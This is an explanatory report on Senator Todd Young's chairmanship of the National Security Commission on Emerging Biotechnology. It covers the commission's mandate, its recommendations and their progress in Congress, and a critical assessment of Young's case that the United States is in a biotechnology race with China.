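# Todd Young and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

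## The commission and how Young came to chair it

Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a bipartisan panel that advises Congress and the president on what advances in biology mean for American defense and security. Congress created the commission through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2022, part of the annual series of laws that set US defense policy. Young joined at the start, in March 2022, and became chair on 12 September 2024. The commission's interim report, dated December 2023, appeared under an earlier chair, the biotechnology executive Jason Kelly, and its final report, with 49 recommendations, appeared under Young in April 2025.

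*Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) defines biotechnology as "the design and engineering of biological systems." Insulin is an everyday example. People with diabetes used to inject insulin extracted from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1978 scientists working with Genentech, then a small California company, put synthetic copies of the human insulin genes into bacteria. Because bacteria read human DNA much as they read their own, they made the human protein, which the scientists collected and purified. Eli Lilly, an Indiana company, began selling the result in 1982. In NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023), the commission's leaders date the birth of biotechnology to this work. Brewers and bakers had been using microbes for thousands of years, but they had to take the organisms more or less as they found them, while Genentech's scientists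 added new genetic instructions to the cell.

The meaning of "emerging" is less clear, and Congress did not define it in the law. The commission uses the term for new knowledge, or existing knowledge creatively applied, that goes into creating novel biotechnologies. This definition is broad enough to cover almost any recent biotechnology. The Congressional Research Service, in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), more concretely describes a group of disciplines and techniques for engineering biology, with uses in medicine, agriculture and biomanufacturing (making chemicals, materials, food or medicines with living cells or their parts). Its example is CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place so that researchers can change a gene there.

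### What section 1091 set up

The U.S. Congress established the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in section 1091 of the FY2022 act, as an independent commission of 12 members in the legislative branch. Its fairly narrow purpose is to examine and make recommendations about emerging biotechnology as it bears on the work of the Department of Defense.

The list of topics for review is much wider. Congress asked the commission to consider how competitive the United States is in biotechnology and biomanufacturing, how it could keep a technological lead, and how foreign investment affects the field. It also asked about support for basic research and about the later stages of testing products and deciding whether the military should buy them. The list also covers workforce and education, the risks of military uses of biotechnology, ethical and environmental questions, international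 standards, digital biosecurity, and ways to share data while protecting privacy and security. The last item is any other matter the commission considers relevant to national security, so in practice the commissioners could set their own limits. They did so in the interim report, which defined national security to include much more than military defense.

Neither China nor artificial intelligence appears in the section, though both later became central to what Young and the commission argue. Both could be covered under the headings of foreign competition and "associated technologies." *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, from Senator Todd Young's office, presents competition with China as the reason Congress created the commission, but that is Young's reading of the motive. Members of Congress may well have had China in mind when they voted, but they did not write it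 into the mandate.

Congress asked the commission to send two reports to the president and the congressional defense committees, an interim one within a year of its establishment and a final one within two. The final report had to be unclassified but could include a classified annex. President Biden signed the act on 27 December 2021 and the commission was legally established 30 days later, which put the original deadlines in January 2023 and January 2024. The commissioners did not hold their first official meeting until April 2023, after the first deadline had passed.

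The commission's powers are modest. It can hire an executive director, staff and consultants, borrow personnel from federal agencies, and accept donated services and property, but not money. It must document these gifts and avoid actual or apparent conflicts of interest when accepting them. Its strongest power is to obtain information from the government. If the chair asks a federal department for information the commission needs, the head of that department must supply it. This is also the only power Congress gave specifically to the chair.

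Section 1091, as Congress first passed it, does not expressly authorize the commission to hold hearings. It also gives the commission no power to subpoena witnesses or make private companies hand over documents, so the commission depends on people who are willing to talk to it. The commissioners have gathered much of their evidence by travelling. In September 2026, as NSCEB reported in *Oregon's Foundational Biotech Landscape Leading Next Generation Innovation in the Pacific Northwest* (2026), commissioner Paul Arcangeli spent a day around Portland, with a roundtable and tour at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and visits to a Genentech plant and a community college that trains laboratory workers. The participants were companies, universities, research institutes, business groups and the offices of elected officials. Such a tour is useful for learning what firms find difficult, but it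 is a poor way to hear from anyone who doubts that the industry needs more help.

The commission also cannot regulate anything or fund programs. Its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), first recommends creating a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. The commission had no authority to set up the office, so its congressional members introduced a bill, the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, the day after the report came out. The measure had still not passed in 2026. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists it as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, offered by Representative Stephanie Bice, a commissioner, with fellow commissioner Ro Khanna among the co-sponsors. Only Congress can appropriate the $15 billion that the commission wants the government to invest over five years.

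Other proposals have fared better. According to the September newsletter from NSCEB (2026), 26 provisions reflecting 25 of the commission's recommendations had become law by 1 August 2026. The commission made this count itself and includes provisions that only partly reflect a recommendation, so the figure is best read as an upper estimate of its influence.

### Who sits on it

Congress gave the majority and minority equal numbers of appointments, so each party filled six of the twelve seats regardless of who controlled either chamber. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee each chose two commissioners, one a sitting member of their own chamber and one an outsider. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders chose one each. Outsiders had to be recognized experts in biotechnology, in its use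 by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy. Commissioners serve for the life of the commission, and the official who appointed one can remove that person only for cause and with the agreement of three quarters of the members.

The four from Congress are Young; Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator from California; Bice, a Republican representative from Oklahoma; and Khanna, a Democratic representative from California. The outside experts are:

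- Michelle Rozo, the vice chair
- Paul Arcangeli, former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee
- Angela Belcher, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- Dawn Meyerriecks, former deputy director of the CIA for science and technology
- Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google
- Alexander Titus, who once ran biotechnology in the Pentagon's research and engineering office
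- Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller

At least four of the seven have backgrounds in defense or intelligence, which suits a mandate about the Department of Defense. Their backgrounds probably help explain why the commission so readily uses the language of strategy.

That makes 11 names for 12 seats, and the home page of the commission's website, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, also gives the number as 11. The likely reason is the departure of Kelly, who would be the twelfth. The law requires a replacement to be appointed in the same way as the original member, but a vacancy does not affect the commission's powers, so there is little pressure to fill the seat quickly. The Congressional Research Service still gave the membership as 12 in April 2025, seven months after Kelly left, probably because it was repeating the number in the statute.

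Congress also provided that the commission would lose any seat not filled within 45 days of its establishment. Counting calendar days, the deadline was 12 March 2022. The Armed Services leaders announced their selections on 17 March, but they may have made the appointments earlier. Khanna later proposed declaring late appointments valid, which suggests that someone was worried about the deadline.

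### From Kelly to Young

The chairs of the two Armed Services Committees jointly pick the commission's chair, and the committees' senior minority members pick the vice chair. The first chair was Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for other businesses. Kelly led the commission through its first official meeting and its interim report.

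NSCEB announced the change on 12 September 2024 in a press release, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024). Kelly said he was leaving to return to "focusing all of my attention on Ginkgo." The two committee chairs at the time, Democratic senator Jack Reed and Republican representative Mike Rogers, thanked Kelly for eighteen months of service and called companies like Ginkgo integral to the government's work on biotechnology and security. Young's selection thus had the backing of a senior figure from each party.

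Some months before becoming chair, Young had invited fellow commissioners to Indiana, where they met people at Purdue University, Indiana University Indianapolis, Eli Lilly and the seed company Inari. Young and Padilla had also introduced three Senate bills, two of them about agriculture, based on policy options that the commission wrote. In an interview with Bio.News, *Sen. Todd Young on biosecurity, National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB)*, Young said the first goal as chair was to persuade colleagues in Congress that the matter was urgent and that they needed to turn the recommendations into law.

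As a senator, Young can advance that aim in ways Kelly could not. Section 1091 gives the chair almost no formal authority, so the difference lies in Young's Senate seat, which gives him a vote, the right to introduce bills and daily access to the people who have to pass them. Holding both roles also makes them easy to confuse. A bill Young sponsors is not automatically a commission recommendation, which is the work of the whole panel. Young's office blurs the line a little when it describes two years of meetings and fact-finding by Young and the other commissioners "as chair of the Commission." Young was a commissioner for all of that time, but he had been chair for just under seven months when the final report came out.

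### When the commission ends

Under the original section 1091, the commission was to close 18 months after it submitted its final report. It released that report on 8 April 2025, so it would have closed around 8 October 2026.

That rule no longer holds. On 1 October 2024 Khanna introduced the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024) in the U.S. Congress, a one-page bill whose official heading misnames the panel as the commission on "Emergency Biotechnology." It would have replaced the 18-month rule with a fixed end date of 31 December 2026. It would also have given the commission six more months for its final report, whose deadline lawmakers had already moved from two years to three. The bill went to the House Armed Services Committee. Congress may have adopted the new end date through this bill or another law, but the commission now works to it. NSCEB's September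 newsletter says that its statutory authority expires that day, and NSCEB's *News & Resources* lists statements and a monthly newsletter issued in November, by which time the old rule would have ended the commission.

In early December 2026, the commission still exists but has less than four weeks left. In February, Young and Rozo called 2026 "our final year" in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). By September, the staff were asking outside organizations what they would do to continue the work in 2027.

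There is no sign that the commission will be extended. An extension would most likely come through the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, but neither of the commission's two published lists of biotechnology measures for that bill includes one. The first list covers amendments that House members offered. The second, in NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026), covers what the House Armed Services Committee put into its version in June, including measures as small as a pilot program on flame-resistant treatments for uniforms. Both lists cover only the House, so the Senate could still add an extension, but the commission is asking its partners to take over, which suggests that it does not expect one.

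## The interim report of December 2023 and its definition of national security

The interim report is mostly a plan for further research. After an opening message signed by Kelly and Rozo, the commissioners used about 35 pages to describe what they had learned and what they planned to study next, including product regulation, AI, biological data and China's investments. On most subjects they said only that they were "considering" or "exploring" a policy. Their firm positions were limited to three bills they drafted, four others they endorsed, and three letters asking officials to fund biotechnology. They planned to give Congress full recommendations in December 2024 but delivered them about four months late.

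Young was one of twelve commissioners at the time, and the interim report's main text attributes only one short quotation to Young alone. The quotation, near the front, calls preserving American leadership in biotechnology "essential for our long-term economic and national security." According to Ripon Advance's *Young applauds interim report from National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, Young issued a nearly identical statement on 10 January 2024 and added that the report's analysis and action items were "critical to our current and future national defense activities." Young's wording pairs economic security with national security, while the commission's definition goes further and makes the economy part of national security.

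### What the commission counts as national security

NSCEB defines national security as the country's "security and defense" and counts three things as part of it:

- national defense
- economic competitiveness, which covers secure supplies of energy and food as well as the "resilience of critical supply chains"
- "strategic geopolitical influence"

Part of the report covers defense in the ordinary sense. The commissioners describe table-top bioreactors (small vessels in which cells make a product) that could produce medicines close to a battlefield, body armor made from a material like spider silk, and an engineered enzyme that could deactivate nerve agents such as sarin in the blood. These are mostly prospects. The Pentagon had funded research on table-top bioreactors for a decade, but they were still not in wide use.

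Including economic competitiveness moves the commission's work much further from defense. Food security involves farm policy, and supply chains involve factories. Competitiveness also involves the rules for selling engineered crops, because slow approvals can hold a company back. Congress had put competitiveness on the commission's list of topics, but as something that bears on defense. Under the commission's definition, a more competitive industry is a gain in national security even if the military never benefits.

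The Plant Biostimulant Act does not clearly fit this definition. Biostimulants are substances or microbes, some as ordinary as seaweed extract, that farmers apply to help crops grow or cope with stress. Padilla's bill would give them a federal definition and exempt them from regulation as pesticides. The commission endorsed it because biostimulants can raise yields and help plants survive droughts and floods.

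The exemption would improve national security only if it made the products cheaper or quicker to sell, more farmers then used them, harvests became larger or steadier, and the country became less exposed to a food shortage as a result. Each step is plausible, but the commission does not estimate how large any of these effects would be, and the United States is one of the world's largest food exporters. By the same reasoning, crop insurance and tractor repair would be national security matters. The bill may well be a good one, but the reasons for it are agricultural.

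It is also hard to think of a biotechnology business that the definition would leave out. A company that uses yeast to make perfume ingredients competes with foreign firms, so it counts. Perhaps the definition excludes only research with no prospect of commercial, military or diplomatic use. It therefore gives no reason to prefer an antibiotic to a perfume, which is a weakness when the commission's job is to advise Congress on where to put limited money.

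There is still a good case for a broad definition of national security, because an army at war needs food, fuel and medicine and gets most of them from civilian companies. During the Second World War, scientists at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that a by-product of corn processing greatly increased the yield of penicillin, and private companies then made enough to treat Allied soldiers wounded in Normandy. A definition limited to weapons and troops would have excluded that laboratory's work.

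The commissioners gave a modern parallel in an October 2023 letter to the congressional committees that control spending. An American company was using biotechnology to reduce U.S. dependence on China for the active ingredients in medicines, but it was manufacturing in Europe because it could not find a suitable plant at home. If China stopped selling those ingredients during a war, the United States could not build the plants in a few weeks.

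However, this argument only supports a narrower definition than the one the commission adopted, limited to goods that the country cannot do without and cannot quickly replace. The commissioners come close to this test elsewhere in the report, where they define a chokepoint as a technical area that is "both necessary and limited." As an example, they suggest that a new way of writing DNA with enzymes might become one. The medicine ingredients would probably pass such a test, but biostimulants almost certainly would not.

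### Regulators, factories and DNA orders

The commission divided its research plan into preparing the government, speeding up innovation and protecting against misuse.

The interim report's clearest example of an unprepared government is US regulation of biotechnology products. Argentina, Australia and South Africa have passed laws specifically for these products. The United States has instead relied since 1986 on a policy called the Coordinated Framework, under which federal agencies apply existing laws, many of them older than modern biotechnology. A tomato engineered to resist a virus can therefore fall under three agencies. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) considers risks to plant health, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether the tomato is safe to eat. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is involved because it regulates substances that protect plants from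 pests, including viruses, as pesticides.

This overlap is not necessarily duplication, because the three agencies ask different questions about the tomato and a shopper might want answers to all of them. The commission says that the framework has produced duplicative processes and that critics have made much the same complaints since its early days, but it gives no figures for how much time or money developers lose. It also heard that the agencies have too few staff, which would cause delays under any system.

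One of the commission's draft bills would make regulators publish at least five years of data on how long their reviews took. Anyone redesigning the system would want that evidence first, and the commission had sensibly not yet chosen a reform. It was considering changes to individual laws, a single process for all products, and separate reviews with coordination required by law.

On innovation, the commissioners found a shortage of pilot plants in the United States. These plants are large enough to show that a process works outside the laboratory but too small for commercial production. Cells that grow well in a flask may do badly in a big tank, so investors want to see a successful pilot run before they pay for a factory. Because of the shortage, American companies often go abroad for pilot runs.

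The commission wanted the government to help pay for manufacturing capacity through the Defense Production Act, which lets the Pentagon invest in industries it depends on. The president's budget for fiscal 2024 included $200 million for biomanufacturing under that act. In the report's main text, the commissioners warn that House and Senate appropriators had proposed "funding cuts" to the overall account. In their November letter to the defense secretary, however, they write that the proposed amounts were below the president's request but "notably higher" than the previous year's funding.

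The evidence for the shortage seems to come largely from companies, which would benefit from subsidized plants. By November 2023 the commission had consulted about 60 government departments, agencies and offices, 174 companies and industry associations, 22 think tanks and federally funded research centers, 33 colleges and universities, and 51 international entities. Companies and their associations made up about half the total. They are the right people to ask about what holds up their projects, but the list has no category for consumer or environmental groups, who might have had other views on the tomato.

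On misuse, the commission found no codified best practices for screening DNA orders. Laboratories can buy custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and someone could try to obtain parts of a dangerous virus this way. Some suppliers check orders against known pathogens and other "sequences of concern," even without federal incentives. But a careful supplier bears the cost of checking, and a customer it turns away can try a less careful one.

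Misuse would count as a national security problem under almost any definition. Yet the commission gave it about three pages, compared with sixteen for the other two lines of work, and none of the commission's draft bills, endorsements or letters was mainly about misuse.

### The agricultural bills

All three draft bills concern agriculture or the regulation of engineered organisms. The commission chose these subjects partly because Congress had begun work in 2023 on renewing the farm bill, which covers crop support, conservation and food aid. The commissioners hoped to get their proposals into it.

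- The Agriculture and National Security Act would give the secretary of agriculture a senior adviser on national security. It would also require a report every two years on weaknesses such as foreign purchases of farmland and dependence on imported supplies.
- The Biotechnology Oversight Coordination Act would create a committee of regulators, chaired by the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The committee would develop one process for deciding whether an engineered organism could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding.
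- The Agriculture Biotechnology Coordination Act would create an Office of Biotechnology Policy within USDA.

The commission also endorsed the Synthetic Biology Advancement Act, which would create a center at USDA for applying synthetic biology (the design of new biological parts and organisms) to food security and farming. The commissioners name Young as its sponsor and list it among "existing" legislation, but they give no bill number, though they give one for each of the other three bills they endorsed. The commission's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024) lists the bill's introduction by Padilla and Young among the events of 2024, so the commission seems to have endorsed it before it was introduced in the Senate. Three of the four endorsed bills had a commissioner as sponsor, so the endorsements show what the members wanted but are not much of an independent check on the bills' merits.

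The proposed USDA office is a modest idea. Several parts of USDA deal with biotechnology, including those responsible for research, regulation, labeling and trade. The office would coordinate their policies, work with the EPA and FDA, and give companies, academics and farmers a point of contact. The commission compared it to the department's Office of Pest Management Policy, which dates from 1998. *New Biotech Commission Issues Interim Report* (McKenzie, 2024), a summary of the proposals for the American Institute of Physics, covers the adviser and the committee of regulators but not the office.

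The draft gives the office no power to approve products or take over another agency's reviews. The developer of the virus-resistant tomato would still have to deal with the USDA, FDA and EPA, though the USDA might be easier to work with.

Members of the commission introduced its agricultural bills in Congress in 2024, and the House Agriculture Committee put elements of them into its draft farm bill that year. Congress kept extending the 2018 law instead of passing that bill. In 2026 the House passed a new farm bill that included the office. That summer John Boozman, the Republican chair of the Senate Agriculture Committee, put the office into the Senate's version.

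The Senate text gave the office $1 million a year through 2031, according to the *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.06.26* (2026) from MassBio, a Massachusetts biotechnology trade association. That would pay for perhaps a handful of staff. MassBio traced both chambers' versions to a bill by Padilla and Young that came from the commission's recommendation. It expected the office to survive negotiations because both chambers wanted it.

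On the day MassBio published this, the Senate committee voted down the whole bill. The dispute was over whether states should pay part of the cost of food stamps, according to Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026). In September the committee approved the bill 12 to 11 along party lines. Zaks (2026), in *After Tense Markup, Farm Bill’s True Test Awaits on the Senate Floor*, called the result a step forward and said the work on a bipartisan bill was only beginning.

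Congress acted much faster on some of the commission's defense proposals. By the end of 2024, it had used the NDAA for fiscal 2025 to require the Pentagon to publish a yearly biotechnology roadmap. This does not show that the roadmap was a better idea than the office, since Congress passes a defense bill every year, while its last comprehensive farm bill dates from 2018. The difference in speed points to a practical drawback of defining national security so broadly, because proposals about farming have to go through the agriculture committees, where a fight over food stamps can hold them up for months.

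On 6 December 2026, the House and Senate agriculture leaders released a compromise, the *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (Senate Agriculture Committee, 2026). It would delay the states' food stamp payments until fiscal 2030, a concession Republicans made after the November midterms (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*). MassBio's argument from August is a good reason to expect the deal to include the biotechnology office, but it was a forecast, and negotiators can drop small provisions late.

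As of 7 December, Congress had not passed the compromise. *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years* (Henderson, 2026) reported that Senate leaders were considering attaching it to that week's government funding package. Supporters hoped for a vote before the end of the year, though *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (MPR News, 2026) described the text as an opening bid in what would probably be a long debate. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced, and the commission will have closed by then.

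## Young's argument that the United States is in a biotechnology race with China

On 8 April 2025, the day the commission released its final report, Young presented its case to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, and Bice, who also took part, had both helped write the report. In *Testimony of Senator Todd Young* (2025), Young called biotechnology "the next phase" of a competition with China and summed up the commission's strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down."

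The argument has five premises:

1. Biotechnology brings military and economic power.
2. China has caught up with the United States.
3. China would use its position against the United States.
4. The United States has about three years to act.
5. Federal money and coordination, together with steps to slow China, would work.

Young's argument depends on all five claims. If the United States had thirty years to respond, for instance, there would be much less reason to commit $15 billion now. The three-year figure comes from the commission, while Young told the subcommittee only that the window to act "is shrinking."

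### Military and economic power

Young listed many benefits of biotechnology for the subcommittee, from larger harvests to storing all the world's data as DNA in a container the size of a school bus. The more convincing military examples are less dramatic. The Pentagon wants companies to use cells to make rocket propellant, jet fuel and ship coatings because its current supplies are at risk. According to NSCEB, the Pentagon awarded 34 companies more than $60 million in grants to plan such factories. Shelf-stable synthetic blood would also be very useful, since medics could carry it without refrigeration and would not need several blood types.

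It is unclear how soon any of this will work at a reasonable price. Table-top bioreactors have progressed slowly, yet the commissioners predict in their final report that platoons will make food, munitions and medicines at the front with equipment that fits in a backpack. They blame slow adoption partly on the Pentagon's buying practices, such as unpredictable orders and product specifications that only conventional factories can meet. Those practices could explain why nobody buys a lubricant that works well, but they are a less convincing explanation for the slow progress of the bioreactors, because the Pentagon was paying to develop them.

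At a later Council on Foreign Relations panel, *Can the United States Win the Biotech Race?*, Young cited a McKinsey estimate that 70 percent of conventionally manufactured things can be "grown in tanks." According to the commission's final report, more than a third of manufacturing industries will use biomanufacturing extensively by the end of the decade. Defense planners cannot tell from either figure which products will be cheap enough to buy.

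### Has China caught up?

Young told the subcommittee flatly that "China has caught up." The final report has a good deal of evidence that China has risen fast.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clinical trials launched by Chinese companies | 3% (2013) | 28% (2023) |
| Chinese share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology | 13% (2010) | 60% (2023) |
| US share of the same papers | 45% (2010) | 7% (2023) |
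| Deals in which Chinese firms licensed their inventions to others | 15 (2019) | 33 (2023) |

The commission also says that the market value of Chinese biotechnology firms grew 100-fold between 2016 and 2021, to $300 billion. That period ends near the peak of a worldwide boom in biotechnology shares, so the increase probably overstates China's progress. The figures on clinical trials are more reliable. John Crowley, who heads the main American biotechnology trade association, told a Senate committee that by March 2025 China had 30 percent of new clinical trials and the United States had 35 percent. Crowley represents companies that want federal help, but his numbers come from a commercial database and roughly match the commission's.

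However, the commissioners also write that the United States "currently leads" in biotechnology research and development, and that it has more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates than any other country. They conclude that it is falling behind "in key areas," a narrower claim than Young's. Young was more careful with reporters before the release. Breaking Defense's *Congressional biotech commission calls for $15B over 5 years to catch up* quotes him as saying that China had passed the United States in some areas and would pass it in others "on current trend lines."

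Later evidence also points to a close contest. In July 2026 NSCEB's newsletter listed a Reuters story about a survey that put the United States ahead overall, but China clearly ahead in two of six sectors, clinical development and supply chain. A December 2025 paper by the commission's staff described China as in "prime position to challenge" American leadership, according to the National Law Review. NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025* cautions that the commissioners have not necessarily adopted the paper's content. Young and Rozo did sign the February 2026 review in which NSCEB declared that "the United States is losing." The evidence for that claim is good in clinical trials and some kinds of manufacturing, but weak for biotechnology as a whole.

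Young's main example was BGI, a Chinese DNA-sequencing company. He said it had bought American technology and become one of the world's largest sequencing companies, used state subsidies to undercut competitors, and opened its biological data to the Communist Party. The purchase and the growth are documented. The commission dates BGI's purchase of the American firm Complete Genomics to 2012.

The evidence on subsidies is less direct. The commissioners call it "emerging" and infer undisclosed state support from the unusual way BGI financed its growth. On data, they cite a 2020 Chinese biosecurity law that would require very wide sharing "if interpreted broadly." It is reasonable to suspect that a Chinese company could not refuse its government, but Young presented this suspicion as confidently as he presented the purchase.

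### What China might do with its position

Young described China's economic strategy as "corner the supply chain, then choke it off." China set a precedent in late 2024 when it cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. But the commission cites a US Geological Survey estimate that a complete cutoff could cost the American economy only $3.4 billion, or about one hundredth of 1 percent of its annual output.

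A cutoff of medicines could kill people, so it matters more how much the United States depends on China for them. The commission writes that the country imports "up to 90%" of its most commonly used medicine, such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen, from China. Elsewhere it puts the figure for acetaminophen at 70 percent, and China's share of imported active drug ingredients at up to 28 percent.

These figures can all be true, because the highest one probably applies only to particular drugs. *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, repeats the highest figure without the lower ones. In an industry survey, 79 percent of the American drug companies included used Chinese contractors for "at least some component" of manufacturing, which could mean one ingredient or nearly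 everything. The dependence is well documented, but to judge the danger Congress would need to know which essential drugs have no supplier outside China.

Young's most striking military claim was that Chinese "super soldiers" are "no longer science fiction." The support for it consists of official Chinese talk of "population improvement," research on the genetics of intelligence, and a Chinese scientist's creation of gene-edited babies in 2018. The scientist was trying to make the babies resistant to infection, and China imprisoned him. Young told the subcommittee that others "have surely followed," but offered no evidence.

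Enhanced soldiers are still conjecture. Intelligence and endurance depend on many genes, each with a small effect, and nobody knows how to edit an embryo to raise either one reliably. A child edited in 2025 would not turn 18 until 2043. Breaking Defense described the idea as at "the very edge of plausibility." Young has said that the classified version of the report covers things China would do to its own people to prepare them for war. These measures may be more practical than gene editing, but the public cannot check them.

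There is stronger evidence that the Chinese government will use biotechnology for repression. It has collected genetic data on millions of people in Xinjiang to identify Uyghurs. This does not show that China plans a biological attack on the United States. The State Department has concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, but it has said only that some Chinese research may violate the treaty banning such weapons.

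China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which is meant to let the armed forces draw on civilian research, makes the country's intentions harder to judge. In *U.S. vs. China*, a June 2026 comparison, the commission argues that because of this policy, any Chinese advance in biotechnology directly strengthens the Chinese military.

An official in Beijing could say the same about the United States, since the commission wants private companies to build factories for the Pentagon and treats health and food as matters of national security. Each government could then see the other's medical research as preparation for war and respond in kind. The commission's best reply is that China has earned the suspicion, for example by withholding information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The commission still recommends working with China on biosafety "where prudent."

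### Whether it is a race

Peggy Hamburg, a former head of the FDA who chaired the panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the race was meant to get the benefits of science to people everywhere or to advance American interests against competitors.

The commission's report opens with a scenario in which researchers in Shanghai invent a drug that effectively ends cancer, Americans use it for years, and China then withholds it during a crisis over Taiwan. The invention would be very good for American patients. The danger comes from relying on a single supplier, and an American company with a license and a factory could remove that danger. Such licenses are common. Alicia Jackson, who runs the federal health research agency ARPA-H, told the same panel that Western drug companies had licensed nearly half of all novel therapeutic molecules from China the year before.

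The United States could lose the race to invent a drug and still be safe, or win it and still depend on China for the ingredients. Young treats the race and the dependence as one problem. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers could consider competitiveness more broadly, "beyond the Department of Defense and China."

### The three-year deadline

The commission warned in April 2025 that without swift action in the next three years the United States risked "a setback from which we may never recover." It did not explain why it chose three years. It also predicted a sudden breakthrough in biotechnology, like the arrival of ChatGPT, and wrote that if China achieved it first the United States would "never catch up."

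The commission's own historical examples suggest that a country that has fallen behind can catch up. Americans invented the airplane, fell behind in military aviation before the First World War, and had enormous air power by the Second. China was far behind in biotechnology twenty years ago and has since caught up.

Perhaps biotechnology will be different because early advantages build on themselves. A country with more factories trains more workers, who can then run more factories. The commission describes a similar feedback loop in China's research parks. That would make catching up slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Young made this more modest case when he told reporters, "We can either pay now or pay a lot more later." He was drawing a comparison with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed to rebuild chip manufacturing after much of it had gone abroad. This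 is a good reason to act early, whether or not there is a deadline in 2028.

### What the commission asked for

The main recommendation is the five-year, $15 billion investment. McKenzie (2025), in *Federal Commission Calls for Multibillion-dollar Biotech Funding Boost*, listed several of the largest items:

- $5 billion for research to make biology predictable enough to engineer
- $1.2 billion for biotechnology centers at the national laboratories
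- $800 million for a network of manufacturing facilities
- $700 million for a shared source of biological data
- $640 million for measurement and data standards
- $490 million, over three years, for research on scaling up biomanufacturing

About $1.2 billion of the total would pass through the Pentagon's budget. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act would separately provide $132 million over five years to set up the White House coordination office, whose director would bring together the agencies' work. Young told reporters, "If you want the Chinese to get ahead of us, spend less," and called the $15 billion a bare minimum.

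That is a slogan, and the commission gives no estimate of how much further ahead the United States would be after spending the money. China's experience is a warning that such spending can fail. The commission reports that by 2021 Chinese governments had announced around 1,800 investment funds, which aimed to raise more than $1.5 trillion for favored industries. It concedes in a note that many of these funds fail because of cautious partners and illicit use of the money, but says they are still useful and cites one that helped launch a successful cancer drug company. A few successes can justify many failures, as in venture capital, but when so many funds fail, their size is a poor measure of China's progress. The commission also wants an American investment fund, and proposes a manager from outside government.

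### The clash with science cuts

According to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), the commission completed its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding, gutted the in-house research program of the National Institutes of Health and pushed out a quarter of the FDA's staff. The commission wants regulators to make decisions faster, which will probably be harder with fewer reviewers.

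The $15 billion the commission hopes to add comes to $3 billion a year, while NIH has a budget of roughly $48 billion. A 7 percent cut at NIH would take away more than the commission's yearly increase, though not all NIH research is biotechnology.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that universities were accepting fewer graduate students and that young researchers were taking jobs abroad. Young answered that the country should "invest more, not less" in federal research, and recalled that he had proposed doubling the National Science Foundation's research budget during work on the CHIPS and Science Act. But he also praised the administration for trying to make research money go further, and said he hoped a more efficient system would replace the old one. An article that the Office of Senator Todd Young (2025) posted that October warned more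 bluntly that without federal support for basic research, "our leadership collapses."

Young's position on research funding is clear enough, but his answer to Gronvall was mild. A senator who believes the country has three years to avoid permanent defeat might be expected to treat these cuts as an emergency.

### Slowing China down

Young told the same audience that half of the commission's "fifty" recommendations were meant to slow China. The published list has 49, and on a generous count about a dozen would restrict, screen or monitor China. Most of the plan is about helping American industry.

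The commission expects export controls on biotechnology equipment to delay a rival less than they did with chips. Such controls work best when a few companies in friendly countries make something that a rival cannot copy, such as the machines that make advanced chips. In biotechnology, much of the value lies in people, data and know-how, which are hard to stop at a border. The commission recommends controls only for specific, highly sophisticated items.

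Limits on Chinese suppliers do more immediate harm, because American companies use those suppliers. The commission writes that small firms often face a choice between doing business with China and going out of business. It proposes building up American alternatives at the same time. This makes sense, but the alternatives are late. Congress provided $400 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 for shared pilot plants through BioMADE, a manufacturing partnership sponsored by the Pentagon. By June 2026 BioMADE had announced three plants, but none was operating.

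### What Congress has done

Congress began acting before the final report came out. Besides the biotechnology roadmap, the fiscal 2025 defense law required a rapid intelligence assessment of China's biotechnology and a strategy for tracking biological threats, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). It also required the Pentagon to set up a secure setting where officials and companies could try combining biotechnology with AI.

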